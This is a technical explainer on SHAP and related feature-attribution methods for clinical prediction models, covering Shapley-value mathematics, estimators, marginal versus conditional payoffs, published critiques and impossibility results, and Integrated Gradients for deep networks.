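# SHAP explanations of deep-learning and time-series models in healthcare

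## Clinical prediction models and what a SHAP value is

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a model's predictions. For a single prediction, such as one patient's risk of dying in hospital, it calculates how much each input moved the prediction up or down from a reference level, usually the average prediction. This kind of explanation is called feature attribution. In healthcare, researchers apply SHAP mostly to models that people can't interpret directly, such as deep neural networks and large sets of decision trees. The calculation comes from a method in game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

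### Predicting deterioration in intensive care

A clinical prediction model uses recorded data to estimate the probability that a patient has a condition or will have a particular outcome later. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting such models, calls the first kind diagnostic and the second prognostic. Clinicians use the estimates to decide whether to refer a patient for tests, watch for deterioration or start a treatment. Well-known examples include the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures. Researchers publish thousands of new models every year, and covid-19 prompted at least 731 prediction studies in the first 12 months of the pandemic.

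Clinical prediction models often target deterioration in intensive care. Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, built a warning system called circEWS from the records of an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. They defined circulatory failure as blood lactate of at least 2 mmol/L together with either mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg or lower or treatment with drugs that support the circulation. Lactate tends to rise when tissues get too little oxygen. Every five minutes, the model scores the risk that failure will begin within the next eight hours, and a score above a set threshold triggers an alarm. On past records, the system caught 90.0% of failures, and it identified 81.8% more than two hours in advance.

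A nurse or doctor who receives such an alarm will want to know what set it off. How hard this is to explain depends on the form of the data and the type of model.

### Tabular data, time series and readable models

Tabular data have one row per patient and one column per feature, such as age, sex or latest lactate. A clinical time series holds repeated measurements of the same patient, often at irregular intervals, and the order of the values and the gaps between them carry information. Hyland and colleagues turned time series into a table with 5,278 columns. They placed the measurements on a five-minute grid and, for each point in time, computed features that described each variable's history: its current value, summaries over several spans of time, past instability, how often staff had measured it, and short characteristic patterns in the curve.

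Deep networks can skip that step and take the sequence itself. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) name three dominant families of these networks in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. Recurrent networks work through the record step by step and carry a summary forward, attention-based networks such as the transformer weigh the time steps against one another, and hybrids do both. The form of the input also affects the explanation. An attribution might go to "lactate, summary of the past hours" for a table and to "lactate at 04:00" for a sequence.

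Some models can be read directly. A logistic regression has one coefficient per feature, and a small decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions. As a baseline, Hyland and colleagues trained a decision tree on the latest values of just three variables: arterial pressure, lactate and the dose of circulatory drugs. The tree's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 88.3%, compared with 94.0% for their full model. This area is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The gap was wider on the precision-recall measure, which is more informative for rare events, with 25.4% for the tree and 46.7% for the full model.

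The full model was a set of gradient-boosted trees. Boosting trains many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the trees before it, and adds up their outputs. The sum of a thousand trees is too complex for a person to follow, even though each tree is readable. A deep network, with its layers of weighted sums, is no easier to follow. Collins and colleagues note that machine-learning models typically do not reduce to a simple equation, and that sometimes even the predictors used remain unclear. Hyland and colleagues also tried deep learning on the Bern data, but boosted trees performed best overall. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, got the same result on three tabular medical datasets. They expect trees to do well where each feature is meaningful by itself and the data lack strong structure in time or space.

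The coefficients of a logistic regression can be easy to read and still give a wrong picture of the data, as Lundberg and colleagues showed with a simulation. They simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, then fitted a logistic regression with other features available. As the true relationship became more curved, the regression began to put weight on features that had nothing to do with the outcome.

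When people cannot interpret a model directly, researchers use post hoc explanations, which they compute after training. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* (Caterson, Lewin and Williamson, 2024) contrasts these with intrinsic explanations, such as regression coefficients, which are part of the model. It also distinguishes individual explanations (more often called local), which account for one patient's prediction, from global explanations, which summarise the model's behaviour over many patients. A drug that few patients receive can dominate the local explanation for one of them but have little weight in the global one.

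### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among players who contribute unequally. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied the idea to individual predictions before SHAP was named, treating the inputs as players (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) then showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form and introduced SHAP values as the common measure. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) later presented TreeSHAP, a fast and exact algorithm for decision trees, in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*.

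Under Shapley's rule, each player receives the average of what they add on arrival, taken over all possible orders of arrival. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, worked through a trade in gloves, where a matching pair earns one dollar and a single glove earns nothing. In a game where one player holds a right glove and two players each hold a left glove, the owner of the right glove arrives first in a third of the orders and completes a pair in the rest, so they receive two thirds of a dollar. Each owner of a left glove completes a pair in only one of the six orders and receives a sixth of a dollar.

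For a model, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the prediction. A coalition is a set of inputs that the calculation counts as known while it counts the rest as missing. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ for the model's prediction when only the inputs in coalition $S$ are known, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

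For every coalition $S$ that leaves out input $i$, the formula subtracts the prediction without $i$ from the prediction with $i$ added. It multiplies each difference by the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, then adds up the results. The fraction in the formula is that share, because there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the inputs that come before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those that come after, out of $n!$ orderings in total.

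For example, a hypothetical model might predict a patient's risk of deterioration from two inputs, lactate and blood pressure. The base risk, predicted when neither input is known, is 10%. For one patient, the predicted risk is 25% when only the high lactate is known, 20% when only the low blood pressure is known, and 50% when both are known. The explanation must therefore account for a rise of 40 percentage points from the base risk.

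| Order of arrival | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 15 (from 10% to 25%) | 25 (from 25% to 50%) |
| Blood pressure first | 30 (from 20% to 50%) | 10 (from 10% to 20%) |
| Average | 22.5 | 17.5 |

The SHAP value is 22.5 points for lactate and 17.5 points for blood pressure, which add up to the 40. Alone, lactate would have added 15 points and blood pressure 10. The other 15 points appear only when both findings are present, and the Shapley value splits them evenly, 7.5 to each. Because a single SHAP value per input doesn't separate the input's own effect from its share of the interaction, Lundberg and colleagues proposed SHAP interaction values in 2018. For this patient, these values would be 15 and 10 as main effects, with the shared 15 listed separately.

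### Three properties

Lundberg and Lee justify the formula by three properties.

Local accuracy means that the base value plus all the SHAP values equals the model's prediction for that patient. In the example, 10 + 22.5 + 17.5 = 50.

Missingness means that an input already counted as missing receives a SHAP value of zero. The property matters mainly for the proof. Its name can mislead in a hospital, because it does not refer to a test that nobody ordered. If the model receives an estimated value for that test, or a flag marking it as absent, the estimate or flag is an input like any other and can have its own SHAP value.

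Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input's contribution grows or stays the same in every coalition, the input's SHAP value does not fall.

Common methods break this last requirement, even though it sounds obvious. Lundberg and colleagues showed how in 2018 with two small decision trees that predict a disease score from fever and cough. In model A, the score is 80 if a patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Model B is the same except that a cough always adds 10 points, so cough matters more in model B. An older method for trees, known as Saabas, follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average score at its split. For a patient with both symptoms, it gives cough 40 points in model A but only 25 in model B, because cough is now at the top of the tree, where Saabas gives less credit. SHAP gives cough 30 points in model A and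 35 in model B. The researchers also showed model A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise above the average score between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an even split, the same as SHAP's.

Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with all three properties. Their theorem draws on Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982), which showed that the Shapley value is the only rule that gives interchangeable players equal shares, distributes the whole payoff, and never reduces a player's share when that player's contributions increase or stay the same. The proof takes the payoffs $v(S)$ as given, so, as Sarpong and Commey stress, someone still has to define the model's prediction when an input is missing.

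### Filling in missing inputs

Most models cannot run with missing inputs. To calculate the risk with only lactate known, the software keeps the patient's lactate and fills in blood pressure from the background data, a set of reference patients often sampled from the training set. It runs the model once with each reference patient's blood pressure and averages the results. The 25% in the example would be such an average. The base value is calculated the same way, but with every input taken from the reference patients, so it equals the model's average prediction for them.

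A SHAP value is thus always a comparison with the background. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee find that an input's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the background average. A patient whose lactate equals the background average gets a SHAP value of zero for lactate, however large the coefficient. The same patient could get a large positive value against a background of healthy adults.

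Borrowing values from other patients can also create patients who could not exist, such as one whose diastolic pressure is higher than their systolic pressure. Marginal SHAP fills in missing values regardless of the known ones, while conditional SHAP draws values that fit them, so the resulting SHAP values have different meanings. In *DynSHAP*, Anokhina, Jürß and Liò (2026) expect this problem to matter for patient records over time, where measurements at one visit tend to resemble those at the visit before.

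### Why exact values are expensive

Each input is either in a coalition or out of it, so $n$ inputs form $2^n$ coalitions. The lactate example has four. Twenty inputs form 1,048,576, each requiring its own average over the background patients, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs. The full circEWS model has 500. In a time series, ten vital signs over 48 hours make 480 players if every measurement at every hour counts as one.

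One remedy is to average over a random sample of orderings instead of all of them. The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orderings sampled.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, usually needs fewer runs of the model for the same accuracy. It recasts the problem as a regression. Every sampled coalition becomes one row of data, with a 1 for each known input and a 0 for each missing one, and the outcome in that row is the average prediction for the coalition. The regression then looks for the base value and the set of contributions that best reproduce these outcomes by simple addition. Rows do not count equally. A coalition of size $s$ has the weight

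$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

With ten inputs, a coalition of one gets a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five gets about 0.0014, roughly 70 times less. The formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so in practice the software fixes those two rows in advance so that the sum starts at the base value and ends at the actual prediction.

The lactate example can be solved by hand. The fixed rows require the two contributions to add up to 40. A lactate contribution of 15 would exactly fit the row with lactate alone. A blood pressure contribution of 10 would exactly fit the row with blood pressure alone, leaving 30 for lactate. Both rows have the same weight, so the least-squares solution for lactate is halfway between 15 and 30, at 22.5, the same answer as before.

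The regression returns the exact Shapley values if it includes every coalition, and an estimate that can differ from run to run if it includes only a sample. KernelSHAP works for any model because it only needs to feed inputs to the model and collect the outputs, but it has to run the model very many times. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining 137,778 mortality predictions from a hospital database would take 300 hours, or about eight seconds each. Faster estimators for deep networks use the network's internal structure.

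TreeSHAP does something similar for trees. To get the prediction for one coalition, it follows the patient's own branch at each split on a known feature. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who went that way. Doing this separately for every coalition would take exponential time, so TreeSHAP sends all coalitions down the tree together. At each branch, it tracks the proportion of coalitions of each size that would get there, because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on size. At the leaves, it converts these proportions into contributions. It can then add the contributions over all the trees because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values.

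For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each, depth $D$ and $n$ features, the computation falls from the order of $TL2^n$ to the order of $TLD^2$. In their 2018 tests, Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds, with no sampling error to check. This speed lets researchers explain the prediction for every patient in a dataset, which global summaries depend on.

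### LIME

The best-known alternative to SHAP is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of a case by switching inputs off at random and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. In an example from the paper, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards that prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

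KernelSHAP works much like LIME and differs mainly in its weights. LIME's weights depend on a measure of closeness that the user picks by rule of thumb, and Caterson and colleagues warn that a different choice can change the explanation. Lundberg and Lee showed that with such weights the contributions need not add up to the prediction, or may violate consistency. LIME's explanations can be kept short, because the user can cap the number of features at what a busy reader can take in. Ribeiro and colleagues caution against generalising from a LIME explanation, because a feature that matters near one patient may not matter for the model as a whole.

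### Reading a waterfall plot and a summary plot

A waterfall plot shows the explanation for one patient. It starts at the base value, and each input adds a bar, usually red and pointing right if it raises the prediction, or blue and pointing left if it lowers it. The last bar ends at the model's output. For the patient in the example, the plot would start at 10%, rise by 17.5 points for blood pressure to 27.5%, and then by 22.5 points for lactate to 50%. The intermediate value of 27.5% comes from averaging blood pressure's contribution over both orders of adding the inputs, and is not itself a prediction. With blood pressure alone, the model gives 20%.

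The first thing to check in a SHAP plot is the units. Many classifiers, including boosted trees, produce log odds internally, and SHAP software often explains those rather than the probability. Bars of equal length can then represent quite different changes in risk. A bar of length 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a 10% risk to about 23% and a 50% risk to about 73%.

A summary plot shows the SHAP values of many patients at once. Each feature has a row, and each patient is a dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour runs from blue for a low value of the feature to red for a high one. Dots pile up where many patients have similar SHAP values. The rows are ordered by mean absolute SHAP value, with the largest at the top. Lundberg and colleagues drew such a plot in 2018 for a model of death within 20 years, trained on 9,932 participants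 in a US health survey. Age was in the top row, and its dots changed smoothly from blue on the left to red on the right, so risk rose steadily with age. In the row for systolic blood pressure, most dots sat near zero and a thin red tail stretched to the right, because high blood pressure made a large difference to the prediction but only for the minority who had it.

A bar chart of average absolute SHAP values, the usual global ranking, would have hidden that tail. Such rankings are still useful. Hyland and colleagues ranked the circEWS features this way, and lactate and arterial pressure had the highest values, as expected, since these variables define circulatory failure. They then built a compact model from 17 of the highest-ranked variables, leaving out those that a second hospital database lacked. It scored 93.9%, compared with 94.0% on the same measure for the full model with 112 variables.

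A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical. In the survey data, people with the same high blood pressure had a range of SHAP values for it. Colouring the dots by age showed that age accounted for most of the spread, with high pressure adding more to the predicted risk of younger people than of older people. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that high pressure may be less surprising in old age, or that it may need years to cause fatal complications. Both suggestions are about people's bodies, but the plot describes the model, so researchers cannot use it to choose between them.

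## What the mathematics lets a SHAP value mean

Marginal and conditional SHAP can give different values for the same patient and model. Both apply Shapley's formula and differ only in the payoff $v(S)$. Most mathematical disputes about SHAP start from the choice of payoff.

### Two payoff functions

Let $f$ be the model, $x_S$ the patient's values for the known inputs, and $X_{\bar S}$ the missing inputs, which vary across the background patients. The payoffs are

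$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The only difference is the condition after the bar, which restricts the average to background patients who match this one on the known inputs.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the two on a model with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose output is $x_1$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and each is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The inputs could be two blood tests of kidney function, creatinine and urea, with 1 for a high result and 0 for a normal one. The model uses only creatinine, but the two results always agree.

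For a patient with two high results, the model's output is 1. The average output is 0.5, so the explanation has 0.5 to divide.

| Known results | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Creatinine | 1 | 1 |
| Urea | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The payoffs differ only when urea alone is known. The marginal calculation then takes creatinine values from all background patients, half of whom have a normal result. The conditional calculation takes them only from patients with high urea, who all have high creatinine. Averaged over both orders of adding the features, the marginal SHAP values are 0.5 for creatinine and 0 for urea, while the conditional SHAP values are 0.25 for each.

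Marginal SHAP identifies which inputs moved the model's output, so an engineer needs it to check whether urea affects the score. Conditional SHAP measures how informative each result is about the output, which is what a doctor needs when they have only the urea result and want to know what score to expect.

A paper that reports "SHAP values" may have used either the conditional or the marginal payoff. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional payoff, but KernelSHAP assumes independent inputs and so computes the marginal one. TreeSHAP has changed over time. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) classes the original version as conditional, although that version cannot credit an input that the trees never use. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) describes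 the later version as marginal.

### Arguments for each version

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal payoff is the right one in principle, and that researchers who try to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates make it worse. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. To learn what one input does, an experimenter would set it by hand and let the others vary as usual. Setting a value is different from observing it. A doctor who observes high urea learns that creatinine is probably high too, but typing a high urea value into the model leaves the creatinine field unchanged. The marginal payoff is the average output after typing in the values of $S$.

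They also tested both versions on linear models, taking an input's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. Marginal values came closer to this standard on both simulated data and recordings of smartphone movement. The test adds little to the argument, because for a linear model that standard is the marginal SHAP value.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Marginal SHAP runs the model on impossible patients, such as one whose diastolic pressure is higher than their systolic pressure. The model never saw such combinations in training, so its output for them can be arbitrary, but SHAP still includes that output in the average. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack that exploits this weakness with a model that discriminates against real people but not in the artificial cases KernelSHAP creates, so its SHAP values make it look fair.

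Conditional SHAP avoids impossible combinations of patient data only if researchers know how the inputs depend on one another. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution of the inputs is typically unknown and must be estimated. For patient records over time, Anokhina and colleagues estimate it by assuming that values depend linearly on those in the preceding time interval. A conditional SHAP value therefore reflects both the clinical model and a model of the patient data, and errors in either can distort it.

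Duplicate inputs cause a further problem because they can change SHAP values without changing any prediction. In the earlier example, lactate had a SHAP value of 22.5 points and blood pressure 17.5. Suppose the hospital's system also exports a copy of the blood pressure under another name, and the analyst counts the copy as a third player. Lactate now comes before both blood pressure inputs in only a third of the orders, where it adds 15 points. In the rest it adds 30. Its conditional SHAP value rises to 25, and the two blood pressure inputs get 7.5 each, or 15 together. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could disagree for this reason.

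One proposed remedy counts only feature orderings in which causes come before their effects, so a copy of the original reading gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the explanation then depends on how much the analyst already knows about causes.

### Many Shapley values

The proof that Shapley's rule is unique does not settle which payoff to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, catalogued the methods that researchers had derived from it:

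- Conditional expectations Shapley is conditional SHAP.
- Baseline Shapley replaces missing inputs with the values of a single reference case.
- Random baseline Shapley averages baseline Shapley over many reference cases, which makes it marginal SHAP.
- Integrated Gradients moves all inputs gradually from the reference to the patient's values and adds up each input's effect along the way. It needs a model with gradients, such as a neural network, and does not work for trees.

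These methods disagree even on simple functions. A model that cubes the sum of two inputs outputs 216 when the inputs are 5 and 1. With a reference value of 0 for both inputs, Baseline Shapley attributes 170 to the first and 46 to the second, while Integrated Gradients attributes 180 and 36. Both results are calculated correctly, because each follows from its own set of axioms.

Shapley's axioms also allow conditional SHAP to credit an input that the model does not use. They give zero to a player who adds nothing to any coalition, but urea can still receive credit because it adds to the conditional payoff. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten inputs (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but conditional SHAP gave non-zero values to the other seven.

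Conditional SHAP works even less well when it matches patients exactly on continuous measurements. If no other patient shares any of this patient's exact values, any one input identifies the patient. The first input added in each ordering then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orderings gives every input the same SHAP value. Counting nearby values as matches avoids this, but the results depend on how "nearby" is defined, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose a definition.

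They also found an error in Lundberg and Lee's theorem that only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Uniqueness also requires Young's condition that interchangeable features get equal credit, which Lundberg and Lee had dropped as redundant. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when three rare findings are all present. One rule adds the findings in a fixed order and credits each with how much it raises the expected output. This rule satisfies all three properties but gives nearly all the credit to the last finding, whereas Shapley's rule gives each finding a third.

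*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) answers the complaint about unused inputs by proposing axioms that cover the model and the data distribution together. Under these axioms, an input must get zero only if it makes no difference to either. Urea is correlated with creatinine, so it makes a difference to the distribution, and a non-zero value for it violates none of the axioms. This defends conditional SHAP as a description of the model and the patients together, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether the model uses urea.

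Kumar and colleagues question Shapley's rule whichever payoff is chosen. For example, if a model multiplies several independent inputs that each average zero, the expected output stays at zero until every input is known. All the inputs therefore get equal SHAP values, even if one is extreme and the rest are ordinary.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A positive SHAP value does not mean that raising the input would raise the prediction. Kumar and colleagues show this with a model that has one input and outputs $2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. At $x=1$ the output reaches its maximum of 2, so the SHAP value is +2, yet any change in $x$ would lower the output.

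Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind. They asked whether someone who sees only the attributions can tell how a model would respond to a change in one input near the patient's current value. An example would be whether the predicted risk rises or falls with potassium. Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

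- The attributions are complete, which is another name for local accuracy.
- The attributions are linear in a specific sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were explained alone.
- The input can vary continuously around the patient's value, and some of the background data lie outside the range of interest.
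- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the patient with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size typically meet this condition.

Now take any two ways the model might behave near the patient, such as rising and falling. For any rule that tries to tell them apart from the attributions alone,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

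Tossing a coin does equally well.

The proof relies on the freedom to change the model's predictions for inputs far from the patient's. Suppose potassium is the only input, and two networks both predict a 30% risk at the patient's potassium level. As potassium increases from there, the predicted risk rises in one network and falls in the other. Both networks can still have an average prediction of 10% over the background patients if their curves bend suitably elsewhere. The SHAP value is then +20 points in both cases.

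This is a worst-case result, because sensitivity and specificity here are the lowest values over all models in the class. The theorem shows that SHAP comes with no guarantee unless the user knows more about the model, but it does not show that SHAP misleads for any particular trained network. As stated, it also does not cover conditional SHAP with correlated inputs, which breaks the linearity condition by giving credit to urea.

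Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images, to test whether ordinary training avoids the awkward cases. They used attributions to guess whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Guesses based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost all the experiments. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

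Despite the theorem, SHAP does recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient reliably describes the effect of very small changes to the input. For larger changes, the user can alter the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model responds to changes in ten inputs, with perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity, provided the model's output cannot change too steeply.

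They apply the result to a study of cancer trials, whose researchers had taken a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival hazard ratio. But a criterion that does have an effect can also have a value near zero, because its contributions can cancel out.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail for very simple functions, even with just one group of correlated inputs. It also proves a positive result for attributions to whole groups, which would mean one value for "kidney tests" instead of separate values for creatinine and urea.

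*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that, under such correlation, no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that it puts every pair of inputs in order. If creatinine and urea carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on creatinine and another an equally accurate model that relies on urea. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change between runs, while one that stays the same will be wrong about at least one model. The only solution is to rank the two inputs as tied. A published ranking with creatinine just above urea may therefore reflect only chance in one training run.

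### Irrelevant inputs with large SHAP values

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to Shapley values on logical grounds. A set of inputs is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at the patient's values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any input makes it insufficient. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. They found models in which irrelevant inputs have larger Shapley values than relevant ones.

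*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four yes-or-no inputs that works like an alarm with a mute switch. The alarm sounds if the switch is off and exactly one of three findings is present. If a patient has none of the findings, the alarm stays silent whether the switch is on or off, so the switch is irrelevant. But when the switch is off for such a patient, its Shapley value is 0.1719, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.1198 each finding gets.

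The arithmetic is correct. The alarm sounds in 3 of the 16 equally likely input combinations. All 3 are among the 8 with the switch off, so learning that the switch is off doubles the chance of an alarm from 3/16 to 3/8. The Shapley value includes that increase, even though the switch makes no difference for a patient without findings.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one combination of inputs. Across all the functions, this happened for about 10% of combinations. In 1.9% of the functions, an irrelevant input ranked first, as in the alarm example. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misleading rankings can occur with any number of yes-or-no inputs.

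The examples could be criticized as artificial and limited to yes-or-no inputs. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva extended them to models with more categories and to published decision trees. One tree makes a diagnosis from inputs such as petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin), neck stiffness and vomiting. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in 151 of the tree's 768 possible cases. In one case, being over five years old and not vomiting was enough to determine the diagnosis. The absence of petechiae was irrelevant, but its Shapley value was −0.1428, about three times the size of the 0.0449 for vomiting.

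A deeper reply is that relevance and attribution can disagree because they measure different things. The absence of petechiae can count against a diagnosis on average even when other findings determine it. Huang and Marques-Silva respond that an irrelevant input should have an attribution of zero, and they prove that the smallest set of changes that flips a prediction never includes an irrelevant input. Another reply is based on the signs of the SHAP values. In the alarm example, the switch pushes towards an alarm and the findings push against one. Marques-Silva and Huang answer that the switch plays no part in producing or changing this prediction.

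The reply that the two measures differ seems right, but accepting it means giving up a common use of SHAP. A clinician who asks whether a result could have been different without changing the decision is asking about relevance, which a ranking by SHAP value does not measure. How often the two measures conflict in hospitals is unknown. The counts treat every combination of inputs as equally likely, but in patients' data some combinations are more common than others. Huang and Marques-Silva propose an alternative score that assigns zero to irrelevant inputs, but computing it requires listing every minimal sufficient set, which is difficult for complex models.

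### Three ways to read a SHAP value

A clinician might take a high SHAP value for creatinine to mean that the model used creatinine, that creatinine predicts the outcome, or that lowering creatinine would improve the outcome.

A non-zero marginal SHAP value for creatinine supports the claim that the model used creatinine. Apart from sampling error, it shows that the output depends on creatinine for at least some of the input combinations that the software tried. An input that the model uses can still have a marginal value of zero. A non-zero conditional SHAP value does not show that the model used the input.

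SHAP values alone cannot show that an input predicts the outcome. Conditional SHAP comes closer because it credits inputs for the information they carry about the model's output, but that information applies to patients' outcomes only as far as the model's predictions are accurate. A marginal SHAP value of zero is no evidence that a test is uninformative. In the two-test example, urea has a marginal value of zero but predicts the outcome exactly as well as creatinine does.

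Neither version supports the claim about treatment. In *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, Brown, Marostica and colleagues (2026) trained models on 620,729 visits to three emergency departments. Triage level was the strongest predictor of admission in their SHAP ranking, and mode of arrival was also near the top. The hospitals admitted 57% of patients who came by ambulance and 27% of the others. Arriving by ambulance is a sign of how ill patients are, so the difference doesn't mean that patients could avoid admission by travelling another way.

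The mistake is easier to make with a drug. Suppose that doctors give a drug mostly to severely ill patients, and that it lowers the risk of death in every group:

| | Severely ill | Less ill |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 160 patients, 40% die | 40 patients, 5% die |
| Untreated | 40 patients, 50% die | 760 patients, 10% die |

Overall, 33% of treated patients die, compared with 12% of untreated patients. The average risk is 16.2%. A model whose only input is whether a patient received the drug will predict 33% for a treated patient, so the drug's SHAP value will be +16.8 percentage points. That value correctly describes the model, but a doctor who read it as the drug's effect would stop a treatment that saves lives.

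Adding severity to the model helps only in part. The model now predicts 40% for a severely ill, treated patient, and SHAP divides 23.8 points between the drug and severity. Marginal SHAP gives the drug −6.1 and severity +29.9. Conditional SHAP gives the drug +7.4 and severity +16.4, because receiving the drug still suggests severe illness. If only severity influenced the doctors' choice, the drug's true effect on this patient's risk is −10 points, and neither version gives that number. The marginal value has the right sign, but only because the table records severity fully. Hospital records often miss part of what the doctor saw.

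Some papers call marginal SHAP "interventional", which invites the causal reading. Janzing and colleagues use the term only for the effect of changing a model's inputs on its output. Changing the drug field from "yes" to "no" in the model that omits severity lowers the predicted risk from 33% to 12%, but withholding the drug from a severely ill patient raises the real risk from 40% to 50%.

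## How attribution is computed for deep networks and data over time

KernelSHAP can explain any model, but it has to run the model on many altered copies of each patient's data. Neural networks allow a shortcut because the software that trains them already calculates gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes. A single backward pass through the layers gives the gradient for every input at once. The main estimators for deep networks build on such passes and are much faster than KernelSHAP, but most of them only approximate Shapley values.

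### Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP

A gradient alone is a poor explanation of a prediction. Suppose a network predicts a 10% risk of deterioration at a lactate of 1 mmol/L, adds 10 percentage points for each further mmol/L up to 4, and stays at 40% after that. For a patient with a lactate of 6, a slightly higher or lower value would not change the prediction, so the gradient is zero even though lactate accounts for the whole rise from 10% to 40%.

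Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan addressed this problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients. The method adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference input, called the baseline, to the patient's values. With $F$ for the network, $x$ for the patient and $x'$ for the baseline, the attribution of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

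Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. With a baseline lactate of 1 mmol/L, the gradient in the example is 10 points per mmol/L over the first three fifths of the line and zero over the rest, so it averages 6. Lactate's attribution is this average multiplied by the distance of 5 mmol/L, or 30 points, which is the full rise. The attributions always add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline's. In practice, software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, calculating the gradient at each one; Fan and colleagues used 50 steps.

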